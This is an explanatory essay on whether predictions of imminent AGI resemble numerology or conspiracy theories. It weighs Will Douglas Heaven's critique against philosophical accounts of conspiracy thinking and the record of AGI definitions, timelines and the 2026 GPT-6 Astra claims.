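# Do predictions of imminent AGI resemble numerology? The conspiracy-theory critique, the rebuttals and the forecasting record

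## What does it mean to say that AGI forecasts resemble numerology?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike AI that does one job, such as recommending films. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out in 2015 to build AGI, and the heads of its main rivals now speak openly of the same goal. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. Researchers, company heads and specialist forecasting groups publish timelines, and some expect AGI within a few years.

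In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article that MIT Technology Review published on 30 October 2025, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven likens predictions of imminent AGI to the work of numerologists who count down to the end of the world. The comparison takes up only a few sentences of a longer argument that belief in AGI works much like a conspiracy theory. Whether the comparison is fair depends largely on what forecasters mean by AGI and what their timelines contain.

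### What forecasters mean by AGI

The phrase caught on as a book title. Shane Legg, who later cofounded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a name that would set his ambitions apart from the ordinary AI of 2007. Legg told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition in mind and thought of AGI more as a field of study than as something people would build.

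Definitions have multiplied since. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Among those they compare are:

- Systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI has a version of this in its charter. It leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them make "most".
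- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a common target in surveys of AI researchers: AI that could do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them.
- Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that equals or beats the top people in nearly every kind of mental work, the learning of new skills included. This is a much higher bar, because the comparison is with the leading expert in each field.
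- Systems with the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, scored across ten domains such as reasoning and memory. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27% and its successor GPT-5 reached 57%.
- Transformative AI, which concerns effects and leaves abilities aside: AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The choice among these can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for HLMI was 2047, while the median for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. Part of that gap is reasonable, since full automation requires employers to adopt the technology as well as someone to invent it. Part of it seems to come from wording alone, and Sarma and colleagues list it among the framing effects that weaken such surveys. Their own report shows how slippery the terms are. In one place they gloss HLMI as machines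 that outperform humans at every task, in another as machines that do most professions about as well as a typical person. (Language models wrote most of the draft, under human review, so this may be a plain slip.)

They also separate three moments that people often treat as one: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

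Some definitions of AGI have little to do with cognition. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to verify than "human-level" ability, but it depends on salesmanship as well as intelligence. The article argues that definitions mostly suit the finances, or the mystique, of the people who promote AGI.

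Because there is no agreed test for AGI, people can also disagree about whether it is already here. In 2023 a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Monroe (2026) writes in *The AGI Inquisition* that in September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI both announced that the age of AGI had begun with GPT-6 Astra. Monroe, a critic of the industry, regards AGI as a marketing term.

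### What a timeline contains

A careful AGI timeline is a set of probabilities for different possible dates. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives the following probabilities for when AGI, on some fixed definition, will first exist. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
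| 2030 | 9% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032 to 2040 | 25%, spread evenly | 75% |
| after 2040, or never | 25%, with no year above 2% | 100% |

The modal year is the most likely one, here 2028. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, here the end of 2031. The median is three years later because AGI cannot arrive before 2027 but might take many decades, which skews the distribution. "AGI in 2028" would be a poor summary of the forecaster's beliefs, even though it correctly gives the mode, because the same table shows a 78% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

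Some newspapers have compared different kinds of AGI estimate as if they were the same. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities around that year. For its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year. His median for AGI was 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031. Nine months later the group released a new model, and several papers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the reporters had compared the old modal year with a figure that the new model produces when every input is set to its median value. This comparison overstates how far the forecasters' opinions had moved. They had moved their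 medians later, but by less, and they conceded that they had not displayed the old medians very prominently.

A timeline also needs a milestone and, usually, a condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts are properly hedged, but the subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", so careless journalists are not solely responsible when readers come away with a bare date.

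### Heaven's argument

MIT Technology Review published the article in "The New Conspiracy Age", a series on how a boom in conspiracy theories is reshaping science and technology. Heaven, who had reported on AI for more than a decade, names three ingredients of a conspiracy theory: a scheme flexible enough to keep people believing when events do not go to plan, the promise of a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and the hope of salvation from the horrors of this world.

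He finds all three in talk about AGI. The scheme is flexible because nobody has settled what AGI is or how to build it, so an objection to one version does not refute the others. He finds hidden truths in the way researchers and engineers mention AGI as a given, as if they knew something he did not, though none could tell him what it was. His main written example is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manifesto published in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, which Heaven reads as dividing people into those who see what is coming and those who do not. He finds salvation in company heads' promises of abundance and of colonising the galaxy. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told him that AGI becomes a kind of god that can relieve earthly suffering.

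Much of the article is history. In the early 2000s most serious researchers thought AGI faintly ridiculous. It became respectable through an annual conference that began in 2008, DeepMind's adoption of the term, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the interest of rich investors such as Peter Thiel. Heaven compares this to the way UFO lore and vaccine scepticism moved from the fringe into government. The comparison is weak evidence because sound ideas can also start on the fringe and gain acceptance. Geologists, for example, mocked continental drift for decades before they accepted it.

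The part about power is more substantial. Conspiracy theorists typically imagine a hidden group in control, and Heaven suggests that in this case the people in control are the ones promoting the belief. An unnamed executive at an AI company had told the magazine that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because the company could not recruit from the trading firm Jane Street if it were further off, and there would be little point if it were closer. Heaven also argues that the belief diverts money from more immediate uses to data centres, and Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, worries that lobbyists talk to policymakers about extinction when they ought to be discussing inequality.

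### The comparison with numerology

Numerology is the belief that numbers carry hidden meanings about people's lives and events. A numerologist might turn the letters of a name into digits and add them up, or search scripture for significant sums. In a well-known modern case, the American radio preacher Harold Camping took 5 to stand for atonement, 10 for completeness and 17 for heaven, multiplied them and squared the result to get 722,500. He counted that many days from 1 April of the year 33, his date for the crucifixion, and arrived at 21 May 2011, which he announced as Judgement Day. When the day passed quietly, he said that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the physical end would follow on 21 October. In 2012 he admitted that he had been wrong.

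Camping's arithmetic was correct, but the numbers he put in had no connection to the event he wanted to date, so the exactness of his answer meant nothing. He learned nothing about the method from the first failed date, at least until the second failure.

Heaven accuses AGI forecasters of both faults. He writes that people predict AGI's arrival "with the precision of numerologists counting down to the end of days". Because they have nothing real at stake, he says, "deadlines come and go with a shrug", and they then make excuses and adjust the timeline. His only detailed example is the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, after which, he reports, believers moved their dates later.

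A forecaster can have either fault without the other. Someone might guess a year without any basis, then abandon the whole idea when the year passes without AGI. Another forecaster might work out a date from good measurements but refuse to learn anything when it proves wrong.

The MIT Technology Review article gives surprisingly little evidence that AGI forecasts are too precise. The arrival dates in it are loose, such as "maybe next year" or, from the researcher David Krueger, about five years, and it names no forecaster who gave an exact date. The criticism fits Lifland and colleagues better, because they report results to the month. They give July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher on one simple extrapolation, and February 2027 on a more elaborate model. These dates are the centres of wide distributions, and the inputs include measurements of how fast AI research is going,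 whereas Camping had no comparable measurements. It is still fair to ask whether such inputs can support an answer to the nearest month.

### How far Heaven takes it, and how others took it

Heaven hedges more than his title suggests. He writes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy theory and that the analogy is imperfect. He says he does not mean to dismiss the results of AI research, including those from people who believe in AGI, and calls them real and often jaw-dropping. After discussing missed deadlines, he allows that the believers may be right.

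Retellings of the article sometimes dropped those qualifications. Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) reprinted part of it under a headline that called this fear "just another conspiracy theory". Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, a sympathetic summary from a centre committed to human exceptionalism, said that AI enthusiasts ignore all disconfirmations, although Heaven had left open whether they do. Others made similar comparisons. Lindsay, for example, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (November 2025), treats the excitement about AGI as a kind of end-times belief and is suspicious of it for that reason.

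Heaven's article includes the most direct replies to his critique. Krueger, who works on AI at the University of Montreal, told him that the belief that AGI will not come is the one that really rests on faith. Krueger sees no obvious reason why it should not come, though he said nobody can be sure. Goertzel said pundits had similarly explained why human flight and electrical power would never happen.

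### Five claims to test

The argument that AGI is like a conspiracy theory contains five claims that evidence could support or undermine, though the comparison itself is too vague to be true or false.

1. AGI has no fixed meaning. The variety of definitions is plain enough. What matters for a forecast is whether its author has picked one and written it down clearly enough that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether the event had happened.
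2. The numbers have no basis. Here one asks what a date comes from, and whether different measurements would have produced a different date. In Camping's case no observation of the world could have.
3. Missed dates change nothing. This calls for a record of what forecasters said before and after a miss, and of whether the revision cost them anything or led to new predictions that could fail in their turn. It also calls for care about what counts as a miss, given the difference between a mode and a median.
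4. Believers appeal to insider knowledge. If so, the case for short timelines should rest on things outsiders cannot inspect. If the data and the models are public, the charge loses most of its force.
5. The belief serves its promoters. One would expect people with money or status at stake to forecast earlier dates than people without. Krueger is an awkward case: he expects AGI soon, thinks it will kill everybody and wants the work to stop immediately. And a motive, even a proven one, would be a reason to check a forecast more closely without showing that it is false.

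The claims about meaning and about missed dates are in tension. If AGI had no fixed meaning, nobody could say that a predicted date had passed without it arriving. Heaven can make both claims only because most definitions share the idea of a machine that matches humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks, and in October 2025 few people thought any existing system did. That agreement is harder to assume after Huang's and Altman's announcements a year later.

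## Which features of conspiracy thinking does AGI forecasting share?

Believing in a conspiracy can be reasonable. Richard Nixon's aides conspired to hide their part in the Watergate burglary, and the reporters who suspected them were right. If AGI forecasting shares a fault with conspiracy thinking, that fault must be something other than belief in a conspiracy, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

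### What philosophers think is wrong with conspiracy theories

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event that gives a significant causal role to a small group of people acting in secret. The theories that people usually deride also contradict an official or obvious account, attribute wicked aims to the conspirators, connect seemingly unrelated events and concern closely guarded secrets. Their main support is what Keeley calls errant data, facts that the official account contradicts or leaves unexplained. After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, for instance, some people seized on early reports that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had received a warning.

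Keeley points out that Watergate also fits this whole description, so the description cannot separate bad theories from good ones. He also does not fault conspiracy theorists for being able to explain away contrary evidence. Someone investigating a real conspiracy should expect false leads, because the people under investigation have reason to plant them. Physicists studying neutrinos have trouble detecting them too, but they don't have to allow for deliberate deception.

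Keeley worries about how much a believer must distrust as time passes and no proof appears. If the BATF had bungled an operation and let the bombing happen, the FBI should have found out. The FBI reported no such thing, so the believer adds the FBI to the plot, and then the journalists who must have discovered the truth and kept quiet. Most people know that gold is an element only because they trust others who have checked, so a person who distrusts enough institutions will eventually have no grounds for believing much.

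Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, treats a conspiracy theory as a faulty way of holding a belief, in which the believer uses the supposed conspiracy to dismiss any contrary evidence that could turn up in ordinary life. Two people can therefore share a suspicion even though only one of them is a conspiracy theorist. For example, someone might think that drug companies are hiding proof that acupuncture cures most diseases, but they would not be a conspiracy theorist in this sense if they wavered when acupuncture failed to cure their flu.

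Napolitano states the condition in terms of probability. Let C be the claim that a conspiracy exists and E any piece of evidence against it. The belief is self-insulated if P(C|E) = P(C), meaning that learning E leaves the believer exactly as confident as before. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows when this could be reasonable:

odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

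Unless the believer was already certain, E leaves the odds unchanged only if it is equally likely whether or not the conspiracy exists. This can be true when the claim is vague enough, as with "Somebody planned the attacks of September 11 and is hiding the truth", which fits any finding. But if government agents demolished the Twin Towers with planted explosives, investigators should find the residue, and their failure to find enough of it counts against that more precise claim. Napolitano considers a believer irrational if they keep amending the story to avoid that result.

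Cassam (2019), in *Conspiracy Theories*, focuses more on the purpose of such theories and treats them as propaganda for a political agenda. In a post about the book, Cassam contrasts them with well-documented theories about conspiracies, such as the theory that al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks. The propagandistic theories also tend to be speculative, esoteric and amateurish.

Many philosophers object to condemning conspiracy theories as a class. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, defends particularism, the view that each theory is as good or bad as the evidence for and against it. Dentith allows that a theory can be suspicious if it has gone years without gaining support, resembles others that investigators have discredited, or requires silence from people with every reason to talk. But these features justify only a weak suspicion, which helps busy people decide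 what to look into first and does not show that a theory is false. Keeley called the Oklahoma City theory "mature", meaning that it had had enough time to prove itself, four years after the bombing. Dentith thinks that may have been too soon, since evidence of a real conspiracy can take time to emerge.

The particularist position implies that even a close resemblance to conspiracy theories would justify examining AGI forecasts but not rejecting them without examination.

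### A forecast has no conspirators

By Keeley's definition, an AGI forecast is not a conspiracy theory, because it concerns a future event and assigns no role to a secret group. Dentith and Keeley, in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, offer a more minimal definition of a conspiracy, but it still requires people with a plan who take steps to keep the public from noticing. The companies trying to build AGI publicize their goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, announced at a press conference with Donald Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Heaven concedes that believers in AGI do not accuse any hidden elite of withholding it.

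It is also hard to find an official account that the forecasters contradict. The nearest candidate is expert opinion. *Genuine Generalism* (2025), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, defines conspiracy theories as those undermined by the testimony of better-placed people, but on AGI those people disagree with each other. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

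That result should worry forecasters who relied on scale alone, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of early-2025 systems would be enough and still expect someone to find the missing ideas within ten years. The respondents also could not consider later developments in AI.

### Hidden knowledge

Heaven objects partly to how AGI insiders talk and behave. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, reportedly led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" When Heaven pressed Ben Goertzel on why people doubt AGI, he answered that most people believe only what they see in front of their faces. Goertzel was attributing the disagreement to a flaw in the doubters without addressing their reasons. Conspiracy theorists often talk about doubters in the same way.

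Heaven is less fair to Leopold Aschenbrenner's manifesto *Situational Awareness*. He tells his readers that they don't need to read it to get the idea, and that believers don't need hard facts because feeling what is coming is enough. But readers can only find out whether the manifesto offers good evidence by reading it.

Some insiders do know things that outsiders do not. Companies test their systems before releasing them, so an employee may have seen results that will not reach the public for months. But unlike a conspiracy theorist's secret, which is never released, outsiders can soon test this knowledge because the companies want to sell what they have built. Microsoft's researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in a version of GPT-4 that was not yet public. Once it was public, anyone could try it, and Goertzel, who expects AGI, decided that it contained no such sparks. In 2025, people who had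 heard extravagant claims about GPT-5 tried it and were disappointed.

The case for short timelines does not depend only on secrets, because forecasters outside the companies can use published test results and released models. The AI Futures Project, for example, publishes its forecasting model and its revisions, so critics who find an assumption weak can identify it and work out how much it affects the forecast.

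### People Unlimited and the problem of selective evidence

The best example in Heaven's article of a belief that no evidence could overturn involves no conspirators. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles at McMaster University in Canada, started out with People Unlimited, a community in the Arizona desert whose members believed they were immortal. Some of them died, including two of the founders. "The general consensus was that every death was a suicide," Cohen told MIT Technology Review. Even when a member died of cancer, the others concluded that the person must have done something wrong.

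This explanation protects the doctrine from contrary evidence, as a cover-up does in Napolitano's account. If every death is taken to show that the dead person had gone astray, no number of deaths will persuade a believer that the doctrine is false. Members could have tested the doctrine by naming in advance those who were living wrongly and would therefore die. According to Cohen, they attributed an error to the person only after the death.

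Cohen sees many parallels with AGI, including magical thinking and a habit of selecting only favourable evidence. Heaven again cites the believers who moved their predicted dates later after GPT-5, rather than concluding that AGI was unattainable, or at least unattainable with language models.

Moving a date later is a concession, though, and nobody in People Unlimited made one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster had given AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and cut this to 25% after trying GPT-5. The forecaster has become less confident in the claim that the disappointment bears on. One underwhelming product is decent evidence that progress is slower than expected but poor evidence that AGI is impossible, so it may be right to move the expected date a lot and only slightly lower the probability that AGI ever arrives.

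A forecaster would resemble a conspiracy theorist if they counted every success as confirmation and every failure as a delay, and could never say which assumption had gone wrong. Showing whether forecasters do this would take a longer series of revisions than the single one in the summer of 2025. Doubters are also tempted to count evidence selectively. If they count the reception of GPT-5 against AGI, they should count the surprise at GPT-4 in its favour.

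### Salvation, and the charge of religion

Like Heaven, Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender hear a promise of salvation in talk about AGI. Writing in Tech Policy Press, they describe a belief in a possibly benevolent "robot god" who will rescue humans from themselves. Some people have taken the idea literally. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes Way of the Future, a formal attempt to organise a community of belief around an all-powerful artificial god.

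Keeley does not include salvation among the marks of a conspiracy theory. The typical conspiracy theorist hopes only to defeat the plot by exposing it, not to escape death. Calling AGI a religion is a comment on what its believers want and fear, not on how they treat contrary evidence. People can revise a forecast scrupulously, or refuse to revise it, whether or not they are religious.

The Social Science Research Council essay *The AI Apocalypse* takes the religious comparison much further. It says that stories about AI follow the same sequence as many Judeo-Christian texts, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. From this similarity it concludes that the warnings should concern policymakers less and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

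A forecast can resemble scripture and still be right. People have told stories about great floods for thousands of years, and rivers still flood. The resemblance may explain why a warning attracts attention or why its authors choose a certain tone. But to show that religious longing produces the dates themselves, one would need to find that people without that longing expect AGI much later when they look at the same evidence. The religious reading also fits Eliezer Yudkowsky poorly, because he expects the upheaval but not the paradise. He has put the chance that developing AGI ends in catastrophe at 99.5%.

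### The argument from interest

Other critics focus more on who profits than on what believers hope for. Hanna and Bender call AGI a vague term that helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has suggested that we need not worry about AI systems' emissions because AGI will solve climate change. When someone promises or threatens AGI, they advise readers to ask which social problems the speaker wants to hide.

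The AI Now Institute argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve everything takes priority over any particular problem. The belief that AGI is near also sustains investment in data centres. Lindsay, who studies security and technology at Georgia Tech, considers much talk of AGI bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech intended to persuade by someone who does not care whether it is true. Lindsay adds that arms contractors gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory, and that established AI firms gain from safety rules that would burden smaller rivals.

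This is close to Cassam's account of conspiracy theories as propaganda. The best evidence for it is the unnamed executive's remark that AGI must always be six months to a year away for the company to recruit. If companies chose their dates that way, the predicted arrival of AGI would stay equally far off regardless of research progress.

Such a motive can justify ignoring a speaker's prediction completely, but it isn't a reason to think AGI less likely than before the speaker made it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, and then hears a company head predict it. If company heads would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, then by Bayes' theorem the listener's estimate should rise to about 39%. If they would say it equally often either way, as in the extreme case of Frankfurt's bullshitter, the listener should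 rely on the other evidence and keep the estimate at 30%.

Some critics treat whether AGI is coming as a secondary question. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay from the magazine *Noema*, which holds that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief that it is coming. That matters a great deal to a government deciding whom to subsidise, but someone who wants to know what will exist in 2030 still has to work out whether AGI is coming.

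Commercial interest also does not explain the differences between forecasts very well. Krueger, who opposes the companies, estimated in October 2025 that AGI was about five years away. In March of that year, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said five to ten. If the need to sell determined the dates, Hassabis should have given the shorter estimate. The AI Now Institute's statement that firms "constantly assert" that AGI is weeks or months away is also too strong, since its own notes include Hassabis's forecast.

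Two people are too few to generalize from, and critics of the industry have interests of their own. Yudkowsky's warnings became a bestselling book, and Hanna and Bender have a book to sell too. The critics and the companies are also not independent sources. Many engineers at the leading laboratories grew up reading Yudkowsky, and Peter Thiel, an early backer of Yudkowsky's institute, became one of the first big investors in DeepMind. When people who have shared ideas for twenty years give similar dates, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. That is a reason to suspect a shared mistake, but it doesn't support the idea that they are all selling something.

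### When the dismissal seals itself

The argument from interest can go wrong in the way Keeley describes. A sceptic starts with the reasonable thought that company heads exaggerate to raise money. When an academic with no shares in any company gives a similar date, the sceptic decides that the academic has fallen for the hype. When another forecaster says that AGI will kill everybody and that governments should ban it, the sceptic calls this marketing too, because it makes the product sound powerful. The sceptic also dismisses good test results because they come from tests the industry likes. The sceptic now distrusts the company heads, their opponents and the measurements, so nothing anyone says could convince the sceptic that AGI is near.

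The published critics do not go this far, though parts of their work point in this direction. The AI Now Institute argues that fears of extinction have helped the industry, which is a claim about effects and may well be true. It would become self-sealing only if readers took it to show that the people who voice these fears cannot mean them. Heaven, too, only asks whether the promoters of AGI are secretly in control. His question is the article's only suggestion of a secret group, since the believers name none.

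Near-certainty can make a belief resistant to evidence even when the believer doesn't suspect a plot. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, using a demanding definition of AGI as a single system that exceeds humans in all areas of cognition. If "approximately zero" meant one in a billion, evidence a thousand times more likely if AGI were coming than if it were not would raise the estimate only to about one in a million. Lindsay has philosophical reasons for the figure and may be right. But anyone who starts so low needs very strong reasons, because later evidence will hardly change their estimate.

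Napolitano's distinction between vague and precise theories suggests how to make the sales-plot theory testable. The claim that "they are all hyping it" fits any evidence. A precise version would be that company leaders privately expect AGI much later than they say in public, or that the dates they give change with their fundraising rather than their results. Leaked internal forecasts could confirm or refute the first claim, and a list of dated statements could test the second.

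A theory about what leaders privately believe also has to account for people who leave. Dentith explains that a conspiracy ought to come to light when its members would lose little and gain much by revealing it. A former employee who showed that an AI company's leaders did not believe their own forecasts would have a very good story to sell, although owning shares in the company might be a reason to keep quiet. After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner instead published a manifesto about how soon AGI would come, and Sutskever founded a company to make superintelligence safe. Both had a financial stake in the belief by then, Aschenbrenner as an investor, so their actions prove little about whether it is true. They do suggest that at least some of the people promoting AGI believe what they say. The anonymous executive is the nearest thing to a defector in Heaven's article, but the executive's remark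 was about which date is useful for recruitment, not which date the executive thinks is correct.

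## Can a forecast of AGI be proved wrong?

A vague conspiracy theory survives because it fits whatever investigators find, and a forecast can be vague in the same way. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning it rules out something people could in principle observe. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, although no number of white swans could prove it.

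Popper's standard, that a forecast can be proved wrong, is easy to meet. Harold Camping's forecast of Judgement Day met it, and was proved wrong when the day passed uneventfully. He failed the standard only when he claimed instead that a spiritual judgement had occurred, which nobody could check. A forecaster who never commits to anything checkable does worse than Camping in this one respect, even if their reasoning is much better.

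Popper also pointed out that nobody can refute a claim that something exists if the claim sets no limit on where or when. "AGI is coming" is such a claim, because however many years pass without AGI, it could still arrive later. A single AGI would refute the opposite claim, that nobody will ever build one, but no amount of waiting could prove it. This difference in falsifiability has no bearing on which claim is true.

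### Dates, criteria and probabilities

Public statements about AGI differ a good deal in how much they expose the speaker to being wrong.

- **A date and criteria.** "By the end of 2028 one AI system will pass these four tests." On 1 January 2029 anyone can check.
- **A date without criteria.** Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in April 2025 that AGI would arrive "within three to five years", as Fortune (2025) reported. The time runs out in April 2030, but people will then have to argue about whether the systems of the day count.
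- **No date.** Masayoshi Son's announcement that AGI was coming "very, very soon" can never fall due.

Careful forecasters add a probability, which makes Popper's standard hard to apply. If someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, neither outcome refutes them, because they allowed for both. Popper knew that statements of probability strictly rule out nothing, since even a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. He suggested that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the theory had ruled them out. That works for coins, which people can toss repeatedly. But AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and an outcome with a 40% chance is not extremely improbable.

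Nobody can refute a forecast of a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, but people can score it, using a penalty that grows with the forecaster's confidence in whatever did not happen. To do that, they need to know whether AGI arrived, so they can't score the forecast if it has no criteria for AGI.

### Four definitions

The best-known definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in the labour market could therefore make an unaltered system count as AGI. Small changes of wording also matter. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) paraphrased the definition with "all" instead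 of "most", which is far more demanding.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The researchers rated ChatGPT "emerging" and thought "competent" was closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The levels make disagreements clearer because people can say which one they mean, but they don't settle them because the paper doesn't fix the list of tasks.

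The scale that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many coauthors published in October 2025 goes further. It compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, which come from a psychological theory of human intelligence and count for 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full or nearly full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The breakdown is more informative than the total, because a system could approach 90% and still be unable to remember what its user told it last week.

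Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, needs criteria precise enough to settle a question. Its main AGI question requires one unified system to do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car when given a robot body, average at least 90% on a broad academic exam with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Even people who disagree about AI could probably agree on whether a system had met these criteria.

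But precise criteria can also make a forecast misleading. Metaculus would not count a system that did every office job better than any human but could not control a robot arm. If such a system appeared by 2030, a forecaster who had predicted "no AGI by 2030" would be right under the Metaculus criteria but wrong about nearly everything people wanted to know from the forecast.

### "AGI has arrived"

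These differences became a practical matter in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that the company did not officially call Astra AGI. On 6 September Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

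Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more equivocal than Monroe's account of a joint announcement suggests. In a podcast interview quoted by Information Age, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Yet in an August interview with *TIME*, he had estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). This forecast has a date and a criterion, but the criterion is a declaration by his own company, so Altman could make the forecast come true by having OpenAI issue one.

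Huang did not define AGI in his post, and he had used at least two definitions before. Nvidia has defined AGI as a system that earns top-tier scores in professional certifications and standardised tests across many fields, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, this time meaning an AI that could start a technology business and make it worth $1 billion. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes that test to Huang, but Fortune (2026) had reported at the time that Fridman proposed it. Huang has also said that AGI has arrived "for certain tasks", according to TechSpot. That qualification drops the one requirement that nearly all the definitions share, that the system be general.

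Whether Astra counts depends on which test one applies.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's: top-tier scores in professional exams | Very probably |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Yes on the lowest rung, where ChatGPT already stood in 2023; open to argument on the higher ones |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Open to argument, because "most" and "work" have no stated limits |
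| Fridman's: builds a $1 billion business | Not shown, for want of such a business |
| Hendrycks and coauthors': a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | No, in the economist Basil Halperin's judgement |
| Metaculus's four tests | Not on the launch evidence, which involved no robot |

Halperin, of the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had tested an AI by asking it to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded after he supervised it for three hours. But he used GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, so his test is poor evidence of what Astra can do.

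Brockman announced that ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations, was "now saturated". Forlini reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a specially equipped harness, the set of tools that a model may use during the test, and 66% with the standard one. Both scores are far higher than the previous OpenAI model's 7.8%, but a forecast that "AI will score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have come true or not depending on which harness counted, a detail that few forecasters would have thought to specify. The foundation that runs the benchmark said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

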